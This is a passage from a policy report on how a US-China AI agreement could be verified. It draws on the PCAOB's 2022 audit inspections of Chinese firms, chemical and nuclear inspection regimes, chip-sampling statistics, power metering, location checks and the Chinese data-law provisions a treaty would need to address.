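The Chinese side could help plan dates, rooms and deliveries without choosing which audits were inspected. The PCAOB's "sole discretion" can therefore be reconciled with the CSRC's advance coordination, despite the apparent conflict that CFO Brew (2022) pointed to. The PCAOB's December *FACT SHEET* (2022) also confirms much of what the CSRC had claimed about its role. It describes Chinese authorities transferring documents and arranging for witnesses to appear.

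China therefore kept routing audit papers through its regulator, the CSRC. Skadden (2021) lists rules that let auditors hand over papers only through a local regulator, along with data protection and state secrecy laws, among the foreign restrictions that had historically impaired the PCAOB's work. In 2022, however, the CSRC no longer withheld any papers the inspectors asked for, according to the PCAOB.

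### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022 to inspect two firms, the mainland firm KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. According to a PCAOB statement, the team was more than double the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual.

The inspectors deliberately chose from the kinds of audits that China had refused to open before, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They started with three audits at one firm and two at the other. They then added two more, one at each firm, in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They added an eighth audit after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. The right to add audits during the visit made it harder for a firm to prepare only the files it expected to show.

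The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2022 that the first batch contained no state-owned companies run by the central government. This is consistent with the PCAOB's description, because provinces and cities also own large companies. But it suggests that the first inspections did not test access to the files Beijing cared about most.

Inspectors read thousands of pages on site. To test whether they could also take documents away, they requested one transfer halfway through the visit and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. For "restricted data", such as information identifying individuals, the agreement had a view-only procedure under which inspectors read the material privately instead of receiving it with the other papers. However, the PCAOB could retain restricted data that it needed to support its findings, and could pass it to the SEC.

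The PCAOB chose the witnesses, and Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* (2022) describes American investigators asking their own questions and using their own stenographers. But Chinese officials took part in the interviews, so witnesses did not speak privately. This probably mattered less than it would in an AI inspection, because investigators could check an auditor's answers against the audit papers, whereas an engineer might be the only source of information about an undeclared training run.

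Some cooperation began before the agreement was signed. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, and the CSRC began handling the PCAOB's document requests in April. On 22 August, four days before the signing, the PCAOB gave the CSRC a list of witnesses, and the PCAOB finished taking their testimony on 11 November as planned. Beijing seems to have decided by the spring to cooperate at least in part, and to have used the agreement to settle how.

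On 15 December, 111 days after the signing, the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding, which restarted the count towards trading bans. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had said in August that the agreement would have to prove itself in practice. In December he said it had done so, "at least in 2022", in a statement reproduced by CCH.

### Findings and penalties

The PCAOB published the results in May 2023. Inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, or 87.5% of the sample. The combined rate for the four largest American firms was 26% in the 2023 inspections and 8% in 2025, according to Bill Flook of Thomson Reuters. The sample was too small to judge Chinese auditing in general, and the audits were picked partly for their risk. Erica Williams,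 then the PCAOB's chair, called the rates unacceptable but said they were consistent with first inspections elsewhere. KPMG Huazhen told CNN that it had taken steps to address the problems.

The bad results are some evidence that the access was real, because a regulator screening the files to protect its country's auditors would probably have produced a cleaner set. They are weaker evidence that China had let inspectors see its secrets. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had blacked out a page, but not that the auditor had written down everything it saw. A CSRC official said in August 2022 that working papers generally do not contain state secrets or companies' large stores of user data. If that is right, the two governments avoided the hardest question, whether foreign inspectors could see such material, because the documents they agreed to inspect seldom contain it.

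Within a year, in November 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC Hong Kong $4 million and PwC's mainland firm $3 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. It also fined a smaller mainland firm, Haoxin, and four of its staff a total of $940,000 for audit failures. In July 2025 it permanently revoked a Hong Kong firm's registration and barred its owner over violations that included some in audits of Chinese companies, according to the PCAOB's *News Releases*.

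### The 2023 confidentiality rules

The CSRC published a draft replacement for the 2009 rules in April 2022, during the talks. The final version came out in February 2023 and took effect on 31 March. The CSRC issued it jointly with the finance ministry, the national archives administration and the national secrecy administration. The secrecy administration, which oversees classification, had therefore agreed to the new terms.

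The new rules dropped the requirement that Chinese officials lead every on-site inspection or that foreign regulators rely on Chinese results. Foreign regulators must work through a cooperation arrangement like the one with the PCAOB, and Chinese authorities provide the necessary help. Lee notes that the draft also deleted a ban on keeping working papers that involved state secrets or major national interests on ordinary computer systems. He suggests this reflected a view that such information should not be in the papers at all.

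The rules kept or expanded other requirements. Working papers produced on the mainland must stay there unless the authorities approve their export. Companies need official consent before cooperating with a foreign inspection or investigation. The rules now also cover companies that are incorporated offshore but operate mainly in China, a structure many Chinese internet firms use to list in the US.

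The most useful change for an AI agreement is that companies now screen documents for secrets before the auditor writes its papers, perhaps a year or more before a foreign inspector asks for them. A company needs approval before giving its auditor a document that contains a state secret or a work secret, and must ask the responsible office if the document's status is unclear. It must also give the auditor a written statement of how it has followed the secrecy rules. Screening this early makes it easier for China to promise papers without redactions.

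The example laboratory could do the same with its model report. If the secrecy administration decided in advance which facts the report must leave out, the inspectorate could receive every page unredacted. However, the report would contain less, and the inspectorate would need to know which subjects it left out.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The arrangement remains in place. In December 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of obstruction in effect against any country. In early 2026 the PCAOB released inspection reports, dated 22 December 2025, on the mainland firm Da Hua and on BDO's Hong Kong firm. The board must reconsider at least once a year whether any country is obstructing its inspections, and since the end of 2022 the law has required only two consecutive years of obstruction before a trading ban.

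The two firms inspected in 2022 audited 40% of the market for US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors. In May 2023 the PCAOB expected its inspections to cover 99% of that market by the end of the year.

The American side has become less stable. Williams left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Canadian Accountant reports that the board survived a serious attempt to abolish it and then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. By August 2026 it had mostly new members and a changed inspection programme, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A smaller inspectorate has less capacity to notice if access to Chinese files worsens, though none of this shows that it has.

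### What an AI agreement could copy

The end-of-2022 deadline worked because the PCAOB had to reassess China by then, and another finding of obstruction would have brought the companies a year closer to a ban. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also sets many deadlines, including 120 days for the first chip register, but a state that filed late would simply be in breach. An AI agreement could set a specific penalty for lateness, such as automatically suspending an agreed benefit.

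Choosing that benefit is harder for an AI agreement. The threat of delisting affected companies that had a strong interest in avoiding it and some influence in Beijing. The example laboratory may not be listed in the United States. Access to advanced American chips is the obvious substitute, but Washington already restricts it, so it would have to ease the restrictions first and then threaten to reimpose them. Beijing might doubt that the easing would last, and Chinese chipmakers might welcome the restrictions' return.

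It also helped that American inspectors dealt mainly with one Chinese agency, the CSRC, and did not have to apply separately to the CAC or the secrecy administration. The CSRC regulates the securities market, and Article 177 gave it a legal basis for cooperation. It passed on documents, produced witnesses and handled personal data. The finance ministry, which supervises accountants, also signed the agreement. The Data Security Law bans sharing data with foreign enforcement agencies without permission. Because the SEC may use the audit papers in its own cases, the arrangement shows that Chinese authorities can grant that permission.

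No Chinese office has an equivalent position for AI. A provision modelled on Article 177 could give one office, such as the CAC or a new national authority, the power to make agreements that bind the others.

Hong Kong was more a compromise than a neutral site. It belongs to China but has its own courts and its own audit regulator, which promised to help. American inspectors could work there without entering the mainland, where anti-espionage law would have applied to them. But Beijing could control what crossed the boundary, as the Congressional Research Service warned. Hong Kong has since become less safe for inspectors. A security law in force there since March 2024 created new offences involving state secrets, so inspectors would now also want immunity.

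The laboratory's incident logs would suit the audit model fairly well. Inspectors could choose which days and accounts to examine, and the CAC could send those logs to a reading room in Hong Kong. Users' health details could be view-only, and the engineer who stopped the agent could answer questions with an official present. Sending the logs to Hong Kong would count as a data export, so the agreement would need to clear it in advance.

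### Where the comparison fails

Working papers are commercial records, such as bank confirmations, invoices and notes on how an auditor tested a figure. A leak might embarrass a company or lose it a deal, whereas the laboratory's cyber results could help a foreign government plan an attack. China's willingness to show working papers is therefore only weak evidence that it would show the cyber results.

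Every listed company publishes its accounts and names its auditor, so the PCAOB could also draw its sample from a complete list of audits. An AI inspectorate would depend on states to declare their chips and models, and inspecting a sample of declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one. A company also cannot leave an AI agreement the way PetroChina left the New York Stock Exchange. If Beijing withdrew the leased hall from inspection because it was too sensitive, the chips would keep running, and the other party could no longer inspect the part that worried it most.

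In 2022 the pressure came almost entirely from the American side, because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money far more than American companies wanted a listing in Shanghai. China Justice Observer reports that the CSRC nonetheless described the agreement as reciprocal, with each country able to inspect relevant audit firms in the other. In an AI agreement, both governments would be asking for access and both would have something to hide. This could make the terms more acceptable in Beijing, where officials could show that Chinese inspectors were visiting Californian laboratories. But when one side refused a request, the other would have a reason to refuse similar ones.

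The file-room method does not work for model weights. An accountant can read a working paper and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but reading the 2.4 trillion numbers that make up the laboratory's model would not show an inspector what it can do. Inspectors would have to run the model on powerful computers, and the obvious place to do that is the site China would least like them to enter.

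## Inspecting a site without exposing its secrets

The American audit inspectors read their files in Hong Kong, but inspectors would have to check a data centre on site. Weapons inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because the factories they check also contain commercial recipes and military equipment unrelated to the treaty. They use managed access, under which the host may hide such secrets but must still help the inspectors resolve their concern. China has accepted this method in hundreds of chemical inspections. It would be harder to use at the example laboratory, because a government agency uses 10,000 of the site's 100,000 chips.

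### Managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's most detailed rules on managed access, in the verification annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, apply to challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, asks states to try to settle doubts by exchanging information first, but they keep the right to demand an inspection. The inspection team may not include citizens of either state, so an American complaint would not put American inspectors inside a Chinese site.

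The host may protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons. The annex gives examples:

- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering displays, stores, computers and other equipment;
- logging off computers and switching off data displays;
- limiting chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present;
- letting inspectors choose a set number or share of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building;
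- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain areas.

Most of these measures would work in a data centre. Staff could cover the labels that name a tenant and turn off the screens that list running jobs. The counterpart to the restriction on chemical analysis would be a device that reports only whether a hall has exceeded an agreed limit.

In return, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect national security but may not use that right to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to resolve the concern. It must also try to show that anything it has hidden or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors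 then assess in their report how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team enters the country | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after the team's arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
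| Within 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary, takes over the monitoring of exits and may take samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it |
| Within 108 hours | The team gets access to the site, on terms it negotiates with the host |
| For up to 84 hours | The team inspects, unless the host agrees to an extension |
| Within 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

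The 108 hours allow 36 for reaching the site and 72 for negotiating its boundary. Inspectors can enter sites the host has already declared much sooner. They must reach the boundary of certain declared facilities within 24 hours, and the briefing before they enter may last no more than three hours. An AI agreement could similarly encourage hosts to register data centres by making inspections of registered sites faster but more predictable.

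Much of the evidence at a data centre could disappear within four and a half days. Chemicals can leave traces in soil and pipes, but an operator can stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would suit a data centre better because it sets a 24-hour limit and allows exit searches. Chemical weapons inspectors may examine departing vehicles but not people or their private cars, which is enough to stop someone removing 10,000 chips but not a drive holding the laboratory's model weights.

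No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, not even the United States, which for years accused Iran of violating the convention. The rules therefore show what governments, including China's, were willing to sign, but not how China would behave if foreigners demanded to enter a military building.

### Chemical inspections in China

China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country, including 508 at civilian industrial plants, according to a Chinese government text carried by China Daily. The total had reached 710 by March 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Many of the non-industrial inspections concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, which Beijing wants inspected. In 2016, for example, these accounted for 11 of 39 inspections.

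China received 33 industry inspections a year for three years, and no industry inspection there so far has found a problem that needed further attention, according to its OPCW delegation's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025). This is China's own account, but other OPCW members could have contradicted it. Industry inspections worldwide are due to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. If China still received 33 a year, it would account for about one in seven.

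Inspections in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention are mostly routine visits to plants the country has declared. The convention limits inspections across two broad classes of ordinary chemical plant to 20 a year per country, or fewer for countries with few plants. China reached 20 in 2016. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, chooses plants in the larger class at random, using software that weighs location and what it knows about each site. It must give at least 120 hours' notice, so Chinese officials have at least five days to prepare, and the inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Even at a commercial plant, the host may use managed access to limit what inspectors see.

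In China, a joint meeting of ministries coordinates the visits, and a national office in the industry ministry manages them day to day. The ministry's 2018 rules require chemical companies above the treaty's thresholds to provide the necessary data, answer inspectors' questions, show them the facilities covered by their mandate and help them take samples. Companies must also provide rooms for the inspectors and their Chinese escorts. Officials who handle the companies' declarations must protect commercial and technical secrets.

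Local authorities also rehearse for inspections. A report by China's National Office for the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, describes an exercise at a petrochemical plant in Urumqi in August 2016 to test whether the region could receive an international inspection. When Xinjiang's industry department circulated the 2018 rules, it told local officials to make sure companies had inspection plans ready.

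A company that refuses or obstructs an inspection faces a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan. Giving state secrets to foreigners carries a prison sentence, so a manager unsure which law applied would have good reason to refuse the inspection. Chemical companies avoid this dilemma because the ministry's rules specify what they must show, but there are no such rules for AI companies.

The convention also limits how the information is handled. A state can designate anything it provides as confidential, and according to a 2008 OPCW handbook, the state has the final say on the level of secrecy. Inspectors may not record unrelated facts, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. The OPCW routinely sends states' declarations to other members, but it can make inspection findings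 less sensitive before releasing them. The forwarding rule in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would not allow this editing, and China has never accepted such a rule for its chemical plants.

### Nuclear safeguards and the plutonium reports

China has more control over its nuclear inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, which are accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including China and the United States, have no such duty. Each has instead made a voluntary offer to accept some safeguards.

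Under an agreement in force since 1989, China gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. China can remove facilities from the list. The agency has inspected only a few Chinese sites, because it has limited money and little reason to spend it looking for nuclear weapons in a country that is allowed to have them. Its findings cover the material at those sites and give no assurance about the rest of China's nuclear programme.

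The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most countries have signed, normally gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring one into force. China's version is much narrower than the standard one. It mainly covers China's nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons, which helps the agency detect secret programmes elsewhere.

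If an AI agreement copied the nuclear model, China would probably list the laboratory's own halls and omit the one it leases to the government. Under the chemical model, China would have to declare every site above a threshold, and the inspectorate would choose which to inspect. The chemical model would be much more informative, and China's 508 industrial inspections show that Beijing can accept it for commercial sites.

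A country can stop making a voluntary declaration, as China did with its plutonium reports. In 1997 China and eight other countries agreed on guidelines under which each would publish its stock of civilian plutonium every year. Plutonium separated from used reactor fuel can also be used in weapons. China reported a stock of 40.9 kilograms as of the end of 2016, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms each. It published no figure for 2017 and had not resumed its reports by 2025.

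China stopped submitting the reports while it was building larger plants for separating plutonium and two reactors that could produce more of it. American officials have warned that these facilities could supply China's growing nuclear arsenal, but China says they are for civilian energy. The missing figures do not prove that any plutonium has gone to the military. China gave no detailed public explanation for stopping, and it broke no treaty because the guidelines were not legally binding. A country could also stop reporting to a voluntary chip register just when the number of chips became important.

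### Limits the United States set for itself

Chinese negotiators could point out that Washington also limits what inspectors see. Under the 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the president can refuse an inspection of any American facility if he decides that it may threaten national security. The convention lets a host protect sensitive things during an inspection, but it does not contain a general right to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

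The same law forbids sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. The convention already requires the host's consent before samples from many ordinary plants go to an outside laboratory, but the American rule bans such transfers in advance, even when a sample might settle a dispute. A comparable rule in an AI agreement would prevent an inspectorate from taking logs or test data out of the country for a second analysis.

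American companies also have some protection, since the government generally needs a warrant to inspect a site without the company's consent. Wilfully refusing an authorised inspection is illegal, and the 1998 law set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) proposed rules on samples and enforcement only in July 1999, more than two years after the convention took effect. The Commerce Department has since published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* to help companies prepare.

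The United States also negotiated an exception for itself in nuclear inspections. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, is much broader than China's and covers most of the standard measures, but a national-security exclusion lets Washington keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance and from related places and information. No outside body decides whether a site qualifies.

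These American limits weaken any demand that China open every data hall to inspectors. If Washington insisted on the same exclusion for AI, a Chinese agency could invoke it to keep inspectors out of the leased hall, and the Pentagon could do the same at its own data centres. Both governments might like that arrangement, but each would have to accept not knowing how much computing power the other had at the excluded sites.

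### Counting the laboratory's chips

Inspectors could check the chip register by examining a sample of the 90,000 chips in the laboratory's own halls. If the register gives each chip's serial number and position, a computer could draw entries at random, and inspectors could go to those positions to see whether the right chips are there.

If 1% of the 90,000 chips were missing, each random check would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is about 0.99^n, which falls just below 5% at 299 checks. An inspection of 299 chips would therefore find at least one of the 900 missing chips about 95% of the time.

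| Share of the 90,000 chips missing | Missing chips | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 900 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 3,000 |

Inspectors would need 459 checks for a 99% chance of finding a 1% shortfall. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so 299 checks would work almost as well at a site with a million chips as at a smaller one. At five minutes per chip, one pair of inspectors would take about 25 hours to do 299 checks, and four pairs would take just over six.

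The laboratory might prefer to open a few servers and let the inspectors check every chip inside, but this would be much less effective than checking chips spread across many servers. Chips usually sit in servers of eight, and anyone diverting them would probably take whole servers. The inspectors could check 304 chips by opening 38 servers, but if 1% of the servers were missing, they would have only about a 32% chance of noticing. They could raise that to 95% by checking one chip in each of 299 servers.

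These checks only find registered chips that are missing from the building. To find unregistered chips, inspectors would also have to choose places on the floor at random and look up whatever chips they found there in the register. They would need a reliable way to identify each chip, since anyone can copy a serial number onto a label. Many modern AI chips contain a secret key that lets inspectors verify their identity electronically, but that test is reliable only if the key stays secret.

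The sample doesn't cover the leased hall. If the whole site were open, 299 checks would limit a likely undetected shortfall to about 1% of the 100,000 chips, or 1,000. With the hall closed, as many as 900 chips could be missing from the open halls, and inspectors could not confirm that any of the leased hall's 10,000 were there, so the possible shortfall rises to 10,900. Checking more chips in the open halls would reduce the 900 but not the 10,000.

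### Checking the closed hall from outside

Managed access is one way to inspect the hall. Suppose it has 20 rooms with 500 chips each. The agency could cover labels and screens and let the inspectors look into any two rooms they picked. If the agency had put undeclared servers in five of the rooms, the inspectors would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of those rooms. That is well below 95%, but an agency planning to cheat would face that risk at every inspection.

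If the agency refused to open any room, the inspectors could measure the hall's electricity. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need roughly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. Regular readings of 26 megawatts from a meter on the cable outside the hall would suggest twice as many chips, or very different ones. A low reading would show that most of the hall was idle or empty.

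Electricity use is a poor guide to what the chips are doing, however. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to use measurements such as power to tell types of work apart when a determined state is trying to hide them. Temporary access to the code would make this easier, but a military or security agency would not allow it. Detailed readings could also reveal when the agency was busiest. The meter could avoid this by reporting only a monthly total, or only whether the hall had stayed under a limit.

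Inspectors could also check the hall's boundary, as chemical inspectors do outside a factory. They could count the power lines and network cables crossing its walls, put seals on doors wide enough for server racks, and film large deliveries. Network cables matter because developers can train a model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. If only a slow connection left the hall, its 10,000 chips could not efficiently train a model with the laboratory's other 90,000 or with a closed hall in another city.

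That would not stop the agency from training a model inside the hall. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into small groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to train a large model together efficiently. The leased hall would need 79 groups. Someone would have to see the wiring to confirm the arrangement, perhaps from the doorway with the equipment partly covered.

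Another remedy is an agreed limit on the hall's total electricity use. On the earlier assumption that each chip runs at half its maximum speed, the hall could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year. With a tenth of the electricity that would take, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^25, one-nineteenth of what the laboratory used to train its model. Negotiators could set the limit high enough for the agency's declared needs but too low for a training run they considered dangerous. They would need to leave a margin for error, because better software or newer chips could perform more operations with the same electricity.

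The two governments could also limit the number of chips that each may keep in closed halls, and assume that all of them are being used to violate the agreement. At the same speed, 50,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions in each country, could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations a year, enough to train the laboratory's model two and a half times. A cap this high would be safe only with limits on the connections between halls or with regular power readings. A lower cap would be easier to verify but harder for either country's military to accept.

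### Monitoring devices and the H20 dispute

Inspectors cannot live at the laboratory, so most proposals also rely on equipment left on site. The devices that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to account for all the computing a site could have done. The laboratory's 90,000 chips provide about 788 million chip-hours a year, and its 78-day training run used about 168 million. The laboratory would declare how it used the rest, and a computer that both sides trusted would rerun a sample of the declared jobs. A large unexplained remainder would suggest undeclared work. The leased hall's 88 million chip-hours, about half as many as the training run used, would remain unexplained by design.

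| Device | What it would show at the laboratory | How ready it is | Why Beijing might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or seal on a door | Whether someone has moved chips | Usable now | It could record staff and visitors |
| Power meter | How much electricity a hall uses | Meters are available, but converting readings into reliable estimates of computing needs research | It could reveal when a government tenant is busy |
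| Network tap | Whether the chips did the declared work | Needs design work and testing against cheats | It would handle the laboratory's data and perhaps its weights |
| Location check on the chip | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that protect their keys better | It would put a foreign-designed function inside Chinese data centres |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared job | In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test | It could also control the chip |

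Most of these devices could not yet withstand a determined state, so for the next few years inspectors would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, seals and interviews.

A location check works by measuring delay. Servers in known places send a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its secret key. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Shanghai gets the reply within two milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be no more than 200 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal. The check fails if someone extracts the key, because another computer near Shanghai could then reply for a chip that was somewhere else.

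This method could suit the leased hall, because it would show that the 10,000 chips were still in the area without revealing what they were computing. But it depends on the agency trusting a function inside the chips, and China has publicly objected to the possibility of such functions.

In July 2025, Washington said it would again allow sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip, and to provide documents. The CAC noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in advanced chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

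Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they had no "kill switches" either. The CAC has not published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The concern about future chips had a clearer basis, because in May 2025 members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad, mainly to catch smuggling. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a commercial reason to discourage H20 purchases. Officials later advised companies against the H20, and their security motive is difficult to separate from the industrial one.

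The dispute matters for an AI agreement because a treaty's location check would be technically similar to the one in the American bill. A Chinese regulator that summoned a company over the mere possibility of tracking could hardly approve a tracking function without new instructions from the leadership. The CAC might have to approve the device and, under the export rules, the readings the device sent abroad.

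If the laboratory bought its 100,000 chips from Huawei instead, Chinese engineers would control the design of any location function, and Washington would doubt the locations it reported. The United States has restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment because it too fears hidden access. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip checks. They think external devices would be easier to add to existing chips, provided that both sides could inspect the devices' design.

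Both sides would also have to be sure that the installed device matched the design. One method is to build ten identical power meters, let Chinese engineers choose five to take apart, and have the inspectorate install the other five. If one of the ten contained a hidden transmitter, the engineers would have a 50% chance of choosing it, and if five did, they would almost certainly choose at least one. American experts could do the same with meters for a Californian site. Examining a power meter is much easier than examining an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

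A device that can only measure is also easier to accept than one that can act. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with checks that double as enforcement tools, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For the leased hall, the simplest arrangement would be a meter outside the wall with no connection to the chips. It would send the national authority only a monthly yes or no on whether the hall had stayed within its limit. Inspectors could compare those answers with the meter's sealed record on their next visit. Beijing would still have to trust the meter's maker, but nobody could use the meter to find out what the agency was computing or to switch off its chips.

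## Writing the exceptions and judging refusals

A meter outside the leased hall could produce a yes or no every month, but an official in Beijing would still need authority to send that answer abroad. The agreement could grant that authority, or China could issue a regulation that does. Two Chinese laws already provide for treaties. The others would need different remedies, and even with well-written exceptions, the other government would have to interpret some refusals.

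### Where Chinese law already makes room for treaties

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars giving data to foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies without approval. It also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under Chinese law and any "international treaties or agreements" that China has joined, or else under "the principles of equality and reciprocity", in the official translation published by the National People's Congress. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has nearly the same wording.

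Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law goes further than Article 36, under which the laboratory would still need approval and the treaty would only guide the officials who gave it. Where treaties "have provisions on the conditions for providing personal information" abroad, Article 38 allows exporters to follow those provisions (English text from Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*). In *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, the Chinese lawyer Jihong Chen (2025) classes this as an exception to the usual routes of a security assessment, a standard contract or certification. A treaty could therefore replace those routes for personal information.

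To use both openings, an AI agreement would have to be binding. The statements that Washington and Beijing issued in September 2026 would probably not qualify, since each government published its own text. China's 1990 law on concluding treaties also requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify any agreement whose terms differ from Chinese law. The agreement would then have to set actual conditions for the transfer. A promise to "cooperate fully on transparency" contains none. A clause along these lines would do more:

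> Each party approves in advance the transfer of the items in Annex 1, including the personal information described there, to the inspectorate to check compliance with this agreement. For China, [named office] gives this approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law. The conditions in Annex 2 on use, storage and deletion replace any security assessment, standard contract or certification for personal information. The inspectorate may not give these items to any court or law-enforcement body. Each party provides the same items about its own developers.

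With that clause, the example laboratory could send its incident logs, including the health details of 12,000 users, without a security assessment. The clause might not cover the national chip register. If officials treated the register as important data, Article 31 of the Data Security Law, which does not mention treaties, would leave its export to rules written by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other departments. The clause would not cover the leased hall's secrets, because Article 53 leaves state secrets to the State Secrets Law and Article 54 leaves military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

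| Rule | Does it allow for treaties? | Other opening | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign enforcement requests (both data laws) | Yes | Reciprocity | The "competent authorities" |
| Exports of personal information | Yes | Exemptions such as emergencies | The CAC |
| Exports of important data | No | The CAC helps write the rules and could add an exemption | The CAC, with other departments |
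| State Secrets Law | No | Disclosure abroad follows "relevant state provisions" | The State Council or the secrecy administration |
| Counter-Espionage Law | No | Supplying information is an offence only if it is unlawful | Lawmakers, by defining lawful supply |
| Technology export rules | No | The proposed list of automatic licences is open-ended | The commerce ministry |

Two of these openings are narrower than they look. Article 4 of the State Secrets Law requires any disclosure mandated by laws and administrative regulations. But the Chinese verb, *gongkai*, means to make public, which is a poor fit for a confidential report to an inspectorate. In the Counter-Espionage Law, the word "unlawfully" applies to providing information but not to prying into it. A treaty could therefore make an engineer's answer lawful but leave the inspector open to prosecution for asking the question, unless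 she had immunity.

The State Council added another obstacle on 13 April 2026. Under the *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026), Chinese officials can designate a foreign government's measure as improper, and nobody may then carry it out or help with it. Someone with a genuine need to comply can apply for permission, stating the facts, reasons and scope, but any approval covers only "a specified scope". Article 4 lets governments with competing claims of jurisdiction settle them by treaty or talks. Requests from an inspectorate that China had joined should be safe from designation, but an American demand for the laboratory's logs under American law could be designated improper.

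A second regulation issued that month tightens supervision of foreigners who collect information on China's supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip register describes part of a supply chain, so the agreement would have to address that regulation too.

Even after ratification, the agreement would be subject to China's 2023 Law on Foreign Relations, which says that carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. Chinese officials would decide whether it did.

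### Five ways to write the exceptions

Published drafts of AI agreements leave much of this work undone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of Scher and colleagues' draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests leaving some details out of the treaty and settling them with each country, as nuclear inspectors do. China and the United States could then each negotiate exceptions, the way China negotiated its right to choose which nuclear sites it offers for inspection. Negotiators would have five drafting choices, which they could combine.

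A general national-security exclusion is the easiest exception to write. It would let each party withhold whatever it considered vital to its security, and no outsider could contest the decision. The United States has such a clause for its own nuclear inspections, so China could ask for the same wording. At the example laboratory, officials could refuse within an hour to answer a question about the leased hall, and reveal nothing. If the laboratory leased a second hall to the same agency, the exclusion would hide another 10,000 chips. Negotiators could limit this by capping the number of excluded chips and making each exclusion expire after a year.

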